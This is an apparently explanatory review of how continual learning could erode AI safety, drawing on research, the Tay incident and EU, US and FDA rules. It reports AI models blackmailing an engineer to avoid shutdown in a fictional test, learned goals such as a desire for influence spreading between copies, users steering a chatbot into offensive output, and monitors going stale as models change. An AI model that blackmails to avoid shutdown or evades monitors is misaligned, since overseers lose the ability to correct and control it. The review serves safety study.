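*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post, argues that learning during use could change a model's goals as well as habits such as refusing, and gives three ways this could happen. It relies on analogy and on what language models already do, and reports no experiment on goals. The introduction to the same series, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, lists experiments on realistic goal change among the work still to be done.

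One route is that developers lose control over what the model learns. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add tasks that reward good behaviour. After release, the tasks come from whatever job the model is doing, which may reward the wrong things. The post compares this to people paid by the hour, who can become less honest about how they spend their time, and to salespeople who get better at manipulating others. This route has the most support, because the misevolution results show that rewarding one skill can weaken behaviour that the rewards don't cover. However, the weakened behaviour was refusal, which is a smaller change than gaining a new goal.

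Reflection could also reorganise a model's values. Richard Ngo, a researcher whom the post quotes, calls this process value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of something simpler and broader. People do this when they start from ordinary moral intuitions and end up as utilitarians, who care only about maximising welfare. A model might begin to do the same when two of its aims conflict, or when it meets a situation for which people have no settled preferences. A frozen model loses its conclusions when the conversation ends unless something stores them, whereas lasting weight updates would keep them.

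This argument depends on models questioning their highest aims as well as the steps towards them, and the post acknowledges that several other researchers disagree about what would prompt such a change. The post also says that the reorganised values could be better ones. The argument applies only to systems that can reason about their aims, which excludes the small plastic controllers that make robots walk.

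The third route is spread between copies. If copies share a memory or weight updates, what one learns can reach the others. Alex Mallen, whom the post cites, argues that a desire for long-term influence would spread more readily than other aims, because a copy that had it would have a reason to pass it on. The evidence so far is indirect. Some chatbots have adopted personas that encouraged users to post text online that would call up the same persona in other chats. In a shared model such as Cursor Tab, changes spread without any such motive, since each update reaches every user.

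These routes could also combine. A model might pick up a bad habit during deployment, reflection might turn the habit into a general aim, and shared updates might spread it to other copies. How far this could go depends mostly on whether something limits how much the updated model can differ from the one that testers examined.

### How durable is alignment training?

Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. The best evidence that it can carry over to new situations comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which a model acting on its own in a fictional office could, for instance, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

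Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI system refusing similar temptations reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for refusing, it fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples brought it to about 1%. Examples in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice worked equally well with 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million, although they looked quite different from the test. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour.

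Kutasov and colleagues then tested whether such gains would last. They prepared four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on documents about the company's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why. All four then went through reinforcement learning, and the benefit of the documents persisted.

That result is encouraging, but the later training was itself aimed at making the model harmless, so it does not show what happens when a model spends months learning to write code or please customers. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. Anthropic also did not test whether the gains reported in *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

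In the same work, however, training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test without improving the separate audits, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such gains may not carry over to other situations. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases, its rate of blackmail fell to nearly zero, but in situations very different from its training it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, a later model.

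These results don't show how long safe behaviour would last in a model that keeps learning from its users. Kutasov and colleagues' warning is about how many situations the training covers, but a behaviour could hold in all of them and still fade as the weights change. Evidence from self-training suggests it would fade if nothing in the new experience supported it. Broad training in the reasons for a behaviour might slow this down, but the experiments so far haven't tested that.

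### What carries over to Hebbian rules?

The basic cause of the lost refusals does not depend on gradient descent. Safe behaviour shares weights with other behaviour, and everyday experience may contain few of the dangerous requests that a system should refuse. A Hebbian rule also changes those shared weights, without any signal that an outcome was bad.

Suppose the unit with weights of 2 and −5 receives a harmful request and complies with probability 0.05. With a learning rate of 0.1 and "refuse" as the correct answer, gradient descent subtracts 0.005 from both weights, whereas the plain Hebbian rule adds 0.005 to both.

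Harmless requests do much more damage. The Hebbian rule adds 0.1 × activation to the first weight each time, so its steps grow as the activation rises, whereas gradient descent takes smaller steps as the unit approaches the correct answer. The table shows how often the unit would comply with a harmful request after a run of harmless ones, given that it complied 5% of the time at the start. The two homeostatic versions bring the response to harmless requests back to 88% after every step.

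| Learning rule | After 20 harmless requests | After 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 6% | 10% |
| Plain Hebbian | 25% | Over 99% |
| Hebbian, all weights scaled by one factor | 47% | 87% |
| Hebbian, moving response threshold | 5% | 5% |

Scaling keeps the unit's activity steady but does not preserve the refusal. Each correction shrinks both weights, and only the first grows back, so the weight of −5 shrinks almost to zero even if no harmful request ever arrives. A moving threshold works better here because it subtracts the same amount from every sum, exactly cancelling the growth of the first weight.

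The threshold, however, adjusts to how active the unit is, regardless of whether the requests are harmful. If a user sent only harmful requests, the unit's activity would be far below its target, and the threshold would fall until the unit complied with 88% of them. A rule that keeps a network's activity stable can therefore make its behaviour unsafe for people.

A single unit is a very simple model of refusal. A network might have a separate unit for refusing, and the Hebbian rule would then strengthen that unit's connections every time it was active. Both safe and unsafe habits could become more fixed in this way. What the network becomes depends on the inputs it gets and on how it already responds to them. Rules that multiply the Hebbian change by a reward could weaken a connection after a bad outcome, but only if the reward is more reliable than the thanks that misled Kongsilp's simulated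 assistants.

### Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known case of users making a deployed system behave badly. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day because it was posting racist and antisemitic messages. In its apology, Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that had exploited a vulnerability, but it did not say what the vulnerability was or which part of the system had changed.

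The public record does not establish that Tay was a neural network retrained by its users, though people often describe it that way. Some of its worst messages only repeated what users had written after the words "repeat after me", which requires no learning. Other offensive replies might have come from stored user messages, from the public text that Microsoft used to build Tay, or from updated weights.

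Tay is therefore good evidence that hostile users can quickly steer a system that takes its material from them, but weak evidence about weight change. A network with a plain Hebbian rule would be exposed to the same kind of attack, even if users never rewarded it, because sending the same kind of message many times would be enough to strengthen the connections involved. If Tay's replies came from stored messages, Microsoft could have found and deleted those messages. To undo the same damage in a plastic network, Microsoft would have needed a copy of the weights from before the attack.

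## How can a changing system be held to behaviour that has been tested?

For small networks, engineers can prove before release that no later update will lower performance on a known task below a set level. They do this by confining every weight to a range of values checked in advance. No such proof covers everything a large network does, so its operators also need learning rules that limit drift, tests during use and a way to undo changes. Each of these safeguards limits learning to some extent.

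### Keeping every weight inside a band

The simplest limit keeps each weight within a set distance of its value at release. Suppose a Hebbian rule increases a weight of 1.0 by 10% a step, and the limit lets it move by 0.2 in either direction. The first step takes the weight to 1.1. The second would take it to 1.21, so the system sets it to 1.2. Each later step would take it to 1.32, and the system sets it back to 1.2.

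Keeping weights within bands stops runaway growth but does not guarantee acceptable behaviour. That requires showing that the network behaves well with every combination of weights the bands allow. This is easy for the single unit with weights of 2 and −5, which complied with 5% of harmful requests. It is most likely to comply with both harmful and harmless requests when both weights are at the top of their bands.

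| Allowed change in each weight | Harmful requests, highest possible compliance | Harmless requests, highest possible compliance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 92% |
| 1.0 | 27% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 97% |

These limits hold for any learning rule and any data. Without a band, the plain Hebbian rule led the unit to comply with more than 99% of harmful requests after it had received 100 harmless ones. With a band of 0.5, the first weight would stop at 2.5 and the unit would comply with at most 8% of harmful requests. But it could also never comply with more than 92% of harmless ones.

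Nobody can test every combination of weights in a network with several layers, so Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, calculate ranges within which the weights can safely change. They pass these ranges through the network layer by layer to get a lower and upper bound on the score of each possible answer to an example. If the correct answer's lower bound is above every wrong answer's upper bound, no weights within the ranges can change the network's answer to that example. They then search for the widest ranges that keep accuracy on the test examples above a chosen level.

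Training can then use any method, and the system moves any weight that leaves its allowed range back to the nearest edge. The proof depends only on the final weights, so it should also hold for a Hebbian rule, although the team tested only gradient descent.

The guarantee covers inputs like those in the test sample, with a margin for chance. With 1,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2,000), or 3.9 percentage points, so a worst-case accuracy of 90% on the sample supports a claim of about 86% on similar inputs. The guarantee no longer applies if users send a different kind of input.

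Training on two handwritten-digit tasks took 43 seconds with certified bands and 16 seconds without them. The bands impaired learning more than speed. In the hardest version of the test, the network has to tell all the digits apart without knowing which task a picture comes from, and it reached only 20% accuracy on the second task. Using a few examples of that task to decide which weights to leave free raised accuracy to 73%, though it varied widely between runs. However, developers rarely have examples of what a system in open-ended use will need to learn next.

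The calculated ranges are also too wide for deep networks. Suppose a unit's activation lies between 0.8 and 1.2, two later units copy it, and the output is the difference between the copies. The true output is always 0, but the calculation treats the copies as independent and gives a range from −0.4 to 0.4. Such errors build up from layer to layer, and the search compensates by leaving the early layers almost no room to change. In their tests with language models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues kept the models frozen and trained only one added layer, which sorted texts into categories such as hate speech.

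*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies certified bands to agents that choose actions. An engineer first lists the unsafe actions in every situation, meaning those with any chance of leading straight to a forbidden state. The method then finds bands within which the network's preferred action is always safe. In small grid worlds, such as a frozen lake with holes in the ice, agents could learn a new task without losing safe behaviour on the old one. Agents that used elastic weight consolidation lost that safe behaviour, because a strong enough reward can outweigh the method's penalty on changing weights.

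The method needs a complete list of unsafe actions, which is possible for a small grid but not for a conversation. It also protects only the original task. If the new task has its own dangers, the old list may not include them.

### Updates that leave the released file intact

Developers often publish language models in a 4-bit format, which stores each weight as one of 16 codes multiplied by a scale that a block of weights shares. Suppose three neighbouring codes stand for 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2. Any value between 0.9 and 1.1 then rounds to 1.0. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, train only the position of each weight inside this interval. With a small safety margin at the edges, the weight in the example is

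w = 1.0 + 0.098 × tanh(z)

where z is the number that training changes. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the weight cannot leave the interval, and rounding it gives back the released code. The update is a separate file, and an operator can withdraw it by deleting that file.

The team taught six sets of facts, one after another, to a published model with 8 billion weights. After each set, all 6.9 billion weights under the constraint still rounded to their released codes. With replay of earlier material, the model ended with at least 92.8% of what it had first learned from each earlier set. But it learned less from each new set. Its score on a new set fell from 76% for the first to 38% for the sixth in one run, and from 82% to 45% in another. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 13.7 points over the sequence.

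Each update also uses up part of the interval. To restore it, the operator rounds the current weights into a new 4-bit file, which changed between 1% and 35% of the codes in the team's tests. It is still unclear whether an operator can repeat this indefinitely. In one sequence of nine such roundings, the shared scales grew by a third and had not levelled off.

An updated model can behave differently even if the operator can recover the old file. Liu and colleagues state that the updated model is a different function and that an auditor has to test it again. In one of their failed training runs, they moved every weight back into its interval, but the model's perplexity was still above 2 million, compared with between 11 and 29 for the released model on ordinary text. The guarantee that the operator can go back is still useful because it covers billions of weights.

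### Rules that forget where they started

A developer can also choose a learning rule under which differences between copies of a network shrink over time. Suppose two copies of a weight start at 1.0 and 0.2, and at every step each keeps 90% of its value and adds the same amount in response to the same input. The gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.28 after 10 steps and to 0.004 after 50. A system is contractive if the distance between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially when both receive the same inputs. A plain Hebbian rule that increases each weight by 10% a step widens the gap by 10% a step.

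Centorrino, Bullo and Russo (2022), in *Modeling and Contractivity of Neural-Synaptic Networks with Hebbian Learning*, prove that some networks with Hebbian rules are contractive. Their units drive one another, their activations have a maximum, and every weight decays. If no outside signal acts directly on the weights, one of their networks is contractive whenever

c × s > 3 × d × h × a²

Here c is the rate at which a unit's activity fades, s the rate at which weights decay, d the largest number of connections into any unit, h the strength of the Hebbian term and a the largest activation.

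This condition requires very weak connections. The largest weight the rule can sustain is h × a² / s, so under the condition no weight can exceed c / (3d). If c is 1 and a unit has 100 incoming connections, the limit is 1/300. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so some networks with stronger weights may also be contractive.

Contraction also rules out having several resting states, so a contractive network cannot store memories as a Hopfield network does. The influence of its starting weights gradually fades. If differences between copies of the network shrink by 1% an hour, less than 0.1% of them remains after a month. That makes the network much easier to test, because copies that receive the same inputs end up in the same state, and the effect of a brief attack fades. But the effect of safety training on the plastic weights fades too, and a user who keeps sending hostile input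 can keep the network in whatever state that input produces. A developer could avoid losing the safety training by keeping safe behaviour in fixed weights and letting only a separate plastic part contract.

*Achieving stable dynamics in neural circuits* (Kozachkov, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes a rule that makes a network contractive whatever its starting weights. When two units are active together, the rule weakens excitatory connections between them, the reverse of Hebb's rule, and strengthens inhibitory ones, as Hebb's rule would. Units that rise together then hold each other back. In simulations the weights did not decay to zero, and the network recovered from a sudden disturbance. But the rule cannot build the groups of mutually exciting cells that Hebb had in mind, because it weakens the excitation between them.

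Sparse connections also help. In a second model, Kozachkov and colleagues show that the limit on the number of inputs to a unit depends on how strong the connections are and how many are plastic. With plausible round numbers (a largest weight of 0.05, a largest activation of 0.1, and gain and leak both 1), a unit must have fewer than 10 inputs if half are plastic and fewer than 20 if none are.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* recommends contractive rules because they should make long-term behaviour predictable, but it reports no measurements. The two sets of proofs concern stability, so they don't show how well a contractive network would perform a useful task.

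### Deciding when learning is on

A gate switches learning on only under certain conditions. The same paper proposes one that would stop a system from accumulating more experience than its testers can make reliable predictions about. For example, if the testers' sandbox predictions hold for 1,000 updates, the gate closes after 1,000 and reopens once the system passes a new test. This limits how far the system can drift unobserved, but the system learns nothing while the gate is closed.

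Many gates open for a different reason, such as a reward or a surprising input. The warehouse drones, for example, learned only when their reconstruction error rose. Such a gate reduces the number of updates but doesn't limit their total effect. If a weight grows by 10% at each update and the gate opens 1% of the time, the weight still grows by a factor of about 2.6 over 1,000 steps and nearly 14,000 over 10,000 steps.

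Surprise may be an unsafe basis for deciding when a network's weights can change. The examples least familiar to a language model may also weaken its safe behaviour most, so a gate that allows weight changes for surprising inputs could select the riskiest ones. Closing the gate for those inputs would be safer, but the system would miss much of what is worth learning. If the network's own activity controls the gate, an attacker can try to open it with suitable inputs, so a safety gate should depend on something outside the network.

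### Retests, trial releases and monitors

If all users share one model that is updated in batches, the operator can test each new version, then release it to a small share of users before everyone else. Suppose a service handles 1 million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. If the new version fails on 1 request in 1,000, about 10 failures will occur on the first day, enough for the operator to notice. If it fails on 1 in 100,000, there is a 90% chance of no failures that day, but about 10 a day will occur after full release. A trial therefore protects against common faults, but only if someone can recognise a failure when it happens.

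Operators also have to test updates together. Liu and colleagues trained four separate updates to a model with 1.7 billion weights, each on facts from a different field. With one update added, the model recalled on average about 95% of the facts that update was trained on. With all four added, it recalled none of the facts, and its perplexity rose from 29 to 343. Training each update to leave the model's other answers unchanged raised recall with all four to 51%.

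An always-on network has no new version to hold back, but its developer could still release the starting weights and learning rule in stages. For example, a few hundred copies could begin learning a month before the rest, so their problems would give a month's warning of what similar users might encounter. Before the full release, this would not reveal changes that take longer than a month to appear, or changes that only unusual users cause.

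Monitors watch a system's inputs and outputs between tests. Developers usually tune them to the model they release, and *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* warns that monitors go out of date as the model changes. A monitor may then raise alarms about things the model has learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure. A monitor that changes with the model would avoid this, but could drift with it.

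Some safety researchers suggest using the released model as a reference. In one version for language models, the operator runs the released and updated models side by side and adds up how much their probabilities for each next word differ. If the updated model gives a word a probability of 80% and the released one gives it 40%, that word adds about ln(0.8/0.4), or 0.69, to the total. With a limit of 5, the updated model could choose about seven such words before the released model took over. The researchers hope the updated model would learn to save its departures for when new knowledge matters most, but they are unsure how promising the method is. It also requires running two models, and a few words within the limit can be enough to approve a dangerous action.

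### Why stopping is not enough

Stopping learning when a monitor raises an alarm keeps the fault from getting worse but does not remove it, because the weights stay at their current values instead of returning to the tested ones. If a weight started at 1.0 and grew by 10% a step, stopping after five steps would leave it at 1.61. Some networks, such as the simulated runner whose weights oscillated, also stop working when their updates stop.

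To restore the tested state, the operator needs a saved copy of it. The operator needs older copies as well as a recent one, because a slow fault may have started long before anyone noticed it. If a system saves a copy every night and the fault began ten days ago, the operator has to go back at least ten copies, which also discards ten days of useful learning.

The operator usually cannot undo a bad day's learning by subtracting that day's weight changes, because later changes build on them. Suppose a weight grows by 10% on Monday, from 1.0 to 1.1, and by 10% on Tuesday, to 1.21. Subtracting Monday's 0.1 leaves 1.11, but without Monday's learning the weight would be 1.1. The gap is small here but grows with every later update. Similarly, when Liu and colleagues merged updates from several sources in repeated rounds, they kept more of the facts but could no longer withdraw one source's contribution.

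Restoring the weights may not restore the behaviour. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose internal state no longer includes an obstacle, so the robot plans a path through the obstacle. Restoring old weights would not correct that state, so an operator may also need to restore activations, fast weights and stored notes. If the same inputs arrive again under the same learning rule, the restored system will tend to make the same changes, so the operator also has to block those inputs or change the rule.

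### Is a local rule easier to audit?

Local rules are easier to audit in one respect, because a record of the activations is enough to explain every weight change that the plain Hebbian rule makes. Explaining a gradient step also requires the error signal from the output.

The records would also be fairly small. A layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others has 1 million weights, but all the changes at one step can be calculated from 2,000 activations. At 20 steps a second and 4 bytes per number, recording the activations takes about 14 gigabytes a day, while recording every weight change would take 500 times as much. An auditor could use this record and the starting weights to rebuild the network as it was at any moment. Operators can also rebuild a network trained by gradient descent if they keep the examples and settings, so the advantage of Hebbian learning here is convenience.

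Knowing why a weight changed does not show how the change affects the network's behaviour. The two tiny networks described earlier gave the same answer before an update, but 1.21 and 12.1 after it. An auditor could trace every change in both to a pair of activations, but would still need to run the networks to see which was dangerous. This is harder in larger networks, because thousands of tiny changes can together alter behaviour even when none matters alone.

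The rules that work best in practice are also less transparent than the plain formula, because normalisation and gates make weight changes depend on more than the two activations. No person chose the coefficients of the evolved rules for walking robots, so an auditor cannot look up the reasons for them.

The argument that local learning rules make a network easier to audit is based only on the rules' formula, because no experiment appears to have tested whether people find faults more easily in such a network. A useful experiment would plant the same harmful behaviour in two networks, one trained with a Hebbian rule and one by gradient descent, and give auditors equally complete records of both.

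For language models, the researchers who suggest comparing each model with its released version emphasise readable memory more than readable rules. They want a system to store what it learns as text that people can inspect, edit and delete, and to reason openly about any memory it uses. One way to do this is prompt optimisation, which Biddulph and Carroll described in 2026. A second model reads the first model's answers and their scores, then rewrites the first model's instructions instead of changing its weights. Biddulph and Carroll concede that one set of instructions may not hold every useful strategy, and that the method performs worse than reinforcement learning on the weights. The researchers who emphasise readable memory therefore suggest combining the two methods, and using text for the changes that matter most for safety.

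Operators can read and delete an agent's notes, though readable memory does not prevent bad behaviour, as the coding agent that kept notes on its successes showed. The researchers also propose a benchmark that scores how interpretable a learning method is, but they worry that it would reward small differences and miss the large difference between text and weights. They accept that weights will store some knowledge more efficiently than text. But they argue that if text memory becomes standard first, developers will build tools around it, and will then switch to a method that changes weights only if it is much better.

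## What do regulators require of systems that learn after release?

Most safety rules for AI assume that someone checks a product before release and again after a significant change, but a system that learns in use changes without anyone deciding on each change. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have taken similar approaches, letting developers describe the expected changes in advance and requiring a new check for anything that goes further. Aviation guidance has so far covered only models that finish learning before they fly. None of these rules treats Hebbian updates differently from gradient descent.

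### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, credit decisions and medical diagnosis. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider (usually the developer) must show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

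*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the requirements or alters its intended purpose. *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user.

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider specified the change at the time of the initial assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. According to *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the provider must also have assessed the change at that point. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Since this wording doesn't mention weights, it may also cover agents that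 learn only by keeping notes.

Suppose a provider documents that its hiring tool will retrain every month on new applications, keep its accuracy above 85%, and shortlist men and women at rates that differ by less than 3 percentage points. A retrained version with a 2-point gap is within the plan, but a 5-point gap is outside it and probably affects compliance, so the provider needs a new assessment.

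For hiring and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider carries out the assessment without an outside body, so it also decides how wide the limits are. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European policy institute whose members include Apple and Microsoft, describes this as a strategic choice. Wide limits mean fewer reassessments later, but the provider has to show that the system complies everywhere within them. For a plastic network, that means checking every set of weights the learning rule could reach.

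CERRE also works through cases that the definition leaves open. If a shop's hiring tool starts to judge existing staff for promotion and to analyse video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Routine retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify, because it may slightly shift accuracy across demographic groups. Lowering the shortlist cut-off in the tool's settings is also hard to classify, as it can change the risk without changing any weights. CERRE asks the Commission for criteria, numerical thresholds where feasible, and lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. These would make classification more predictable, though thresholds work only if somebody measures the system often enough to notice when it crosses one.

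### Feedback loops

Article 15 also requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A hiring tool that learns from recruiters' choices carries this risk, because recruiters choose mostly from its shortlists. Suppose two equally qualified groups apply in equal numbers and the tool's first shortlist is 55% group A. If each retraining raises the odds that a shortlisted applicant is from group A by 10%, the group's share reaches 66% after five rounds, although the applicants have not changed.

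A plain Hebbian rule creates a more direct loop than the one the article mentions, in which outputs influence inputs. A unit's own activation is part of the formula for its next weight change, so the output changes the weights without passing through any input. A court might still apply the article's general duty of robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret that duty as a demand for resilience against disruptions to performance, and runaway weights would disrupt performance.

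### When the EU duties start

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, were not postponed.

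| Duties | Start date |
|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

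The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems and the requirements for them. Article 43 is in a later part of the Act, which was given no new date, but it cannot apply until a system can be classified as high-risk.

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The regulation does not make clear whether learned weights are part of the design. If they are, a system that learns could lose the exemption just by being used. If they aren't, a hiring tool released in November 2027 could keep learning for years without coming under the high-risk rules.

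### General-purpose models in Europe and California

A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to compare a change with, so the EU considers who made the change and how much compute it used. A model changed by its own provider is legally still the same model, according to *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the European Commission's guidelines. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

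Compute is a poor measure of how much learning has changed a model. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train and one customer's copy used 10¹⁹ operations to learn every night, the copy would take about 900 years to reach the threshold of one third of the original training compute. Yet models that Bakman and colleagues had deliberately made fragile lost most of their safe behaviour after a single training step.

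The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. Companies that sign it commit to a full risk assessment before release and to lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a date or an amount of compute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signatories must also complete the full process before a significant update.

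Signatories must also review their safety procedures every 12 months, or sooner if a model has developed, or is likely to develop, "materially changed capabilities and/or propensities". This test applies whatever caused the change, so it suits a model that learns in use. But the company has to detect the change first, and a model that learns continuously has no separate updates to assess in advance.

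California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, has a similar weakness, because it sets no threshold for when gradual learning becomes a substantial modification. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a report on a model's intended uses and limits before or when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an old one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety framework how they decide when a modification is large enough to count as substantial. They could set a sensible limit for gradual learning there.

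### Change control plans for medical devices

The U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed scheme for medical devices. Ordinarily, a manufacturer needs the agency's permission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

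The FDA's final December 2024 guidance for AI software in medical devices recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing a device after release have three parts. The first describes each planned change, including whether the software will make it automatically and whether it will be the same on all devices or differ between hospitals. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it against pass marks fixed in advance, and releasing the update. The third is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

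For example, software that flags possible pneumonia on adult chest X-rays might have a plan that allows retraining every three months on new images from the same types of scanner. Each new version would have to flag at least 90% of patients who have pneumonia and clear at least 85% of those who don't.

| Change | Within the plan? | What the manufacturer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained version flags 93% and clears 87% | Yes | Release it |
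| Retrained version flags 95% but clears 82% | No, it fails a pass mark | Keep the old version |
| Software also reads children's X-rays | No, the patients are different | Apply to the FDA |
| Software also looks for broken ribs | No, the purpose is different | Apply to the FDA |
| Weights change after every image | No, the plan describes retraining every three months | Apply to the FDA |

The pass marks need to stay the same from one update to the next. If the plan only required each version to be no more than 1 percentage point worse than the one before, ten updates in a row could pass while the share of pneumonia patients the system flags fell from 95% to 85%.

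The scheme suits batch updates because the manufacturer can test each version before patients depend on it. The guidance does not rule out automatic changes, so a manufacturer could propose a device that learns continuously. The manufacturer would have to show in its protocol that every state the device could reach is acceptable, perhaps by keeping the weights within tested ranges. The scheme also depends on knowing the right answers, which doctors can eventually confirm for pneumonia.

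### Why aviation stops at trained models

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models that finish learning before operation. SAE International and EUROCAE, two standards bodies, planned the same limit for the first edition of their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324. A manufacturer can still retrain a model on the ground, but the new version needs approval as a change to the aircraft.

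The main obstacle to letting aircraft systems learn in service is the way engineers show that an aircraft is safe. On large aircraft, a failure that would cause a crash should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by flying alone would take about 3 billion hours without such a failure, or more than 8,000 years for a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly ten hours a day. Engineers therefore rely on analysing a fixed design, and every aircraft in service must match the approved design. Aircraft that each kept learning would soon differ from it.

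A drawback of this limit is that it rules out controllers that adapt to damage in flight. Mathematical bounds on the weights could eventually give regulators the analysis they need, but the proofs so far cover only small networks.

The AI Act will not change this directly, because it applies to aircraft only through aviation law. The Commission must bring that law into line with the Act's high-risk requirements, including the one on feedback loops, but those requirements do not include Article 43's exemption for planned learning. The 2026 regulation moved machinery, which includes industrial robots, to a similar arrangement.

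### Rules tied to one model

A further problem is that most of these rules apply to one identifiable model or product. Wilf-Townsend argues that if models gain abilities from the people who use them, regulators will no longer be able to tell from training compute which models deserve attention. Audits would also go out of date, for instance if a model gave little help with biological weapons when audited but later learned more through ordinary work at a pharmaceutical company.

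Checking each system separately can also miss risks that arise when systems interact. In an example from CERRE, one hospital program rates patients' risk before surgery, and a second uses that rating to set how easily an alarm sounds afterwards. The first program's provider retrains it within its approved plan. The second program, though unchanged, now receives ratings unlike those its own provider tested it with. Some patients may get a less sensitive alarm as a result, although neither program has undergone a substantial modification.

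In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue that tests before release are becoming less informative because better tools, more computing time per answer and access to restricted data already make models more capable after release. They warn that continued learning could make those tests even less informative, through planted data or lost safety training. Most of the team work at Google DeepMind, which has an interest in how AI is regulated, but their argument implies more oversight after release.

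They discuss the objection that the underlying model may still determine most of what a system can do. They agree that rules for models remain useful, but want to add rules for the systems built on models, the companies that provide them and the cloud services that run them. Continued learning strengthens their case only if it changes behaviour substantially.

The first remedy they suggest is monitoring after release, which is easiest when the provider runs every copy on its own computers. If people run copies themselves, the provider may see nothing, and Wilf-Townsend notes that continuously monitoring each person's copy would raise serious privacy concerns.

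Wilf-Townsend also suggests regulating how developers allow their models to change. Some experts want rules that apply to a company's conduct instead of its individual models, but these too could fail if the important changes happen after release. Rules about the learning process would avoid part of this problem, because the developer still chooses the learning rule, its limits and what the system records. The FDA's plans for medical devices already work this way. For general-purpose assistants, regulators would first need a measurable standard of acceptable behaviour.

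### Who is liable for what a system learns?

Wilf-Townsend gives the example of a developer that makes sure its model does not discriminate by race. Another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent uses it for months. The model learns from this use to discriminate against clients, though no one intended it.

The agent's use caused the change, but the agent was the least able to foresee or detect it. The developer has the expertise but no longer controls the copy. The company between them knew the insurance business and chose to sell a tool that learns, so there is a good case for making it responsible for ordinary use. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users liable when they deliberately teach a model to do something illegal, but leaves open how much blame the developer should share for making that possible.

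Under the AI Act, pricing life or health insurance will count as a high-risk use, and anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. It is unclear whether an insurance agent who merely uses a system that learns has modified it. CERRE sees a similar difficulty with AI agents that drift into high-risk tasks on their own, because the Act is written as if somebody chose the new purpose.

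The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, is clearer about physical harm. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning after release, and according to the preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. If a robot with plastic weights learned a dangerous movement and injured someone, the manufacturer could not escape liability just by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory. However, discrimination alone is not grounds for a claim, so the directive would not help the insurance agent's clients.

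Applying any of these rules would also require evidence of when the fault arose. If nobody kept the released weights and a record of what the copy learned from, the clients could not show whether the model discriminated from the start or learned to do so from the agent.
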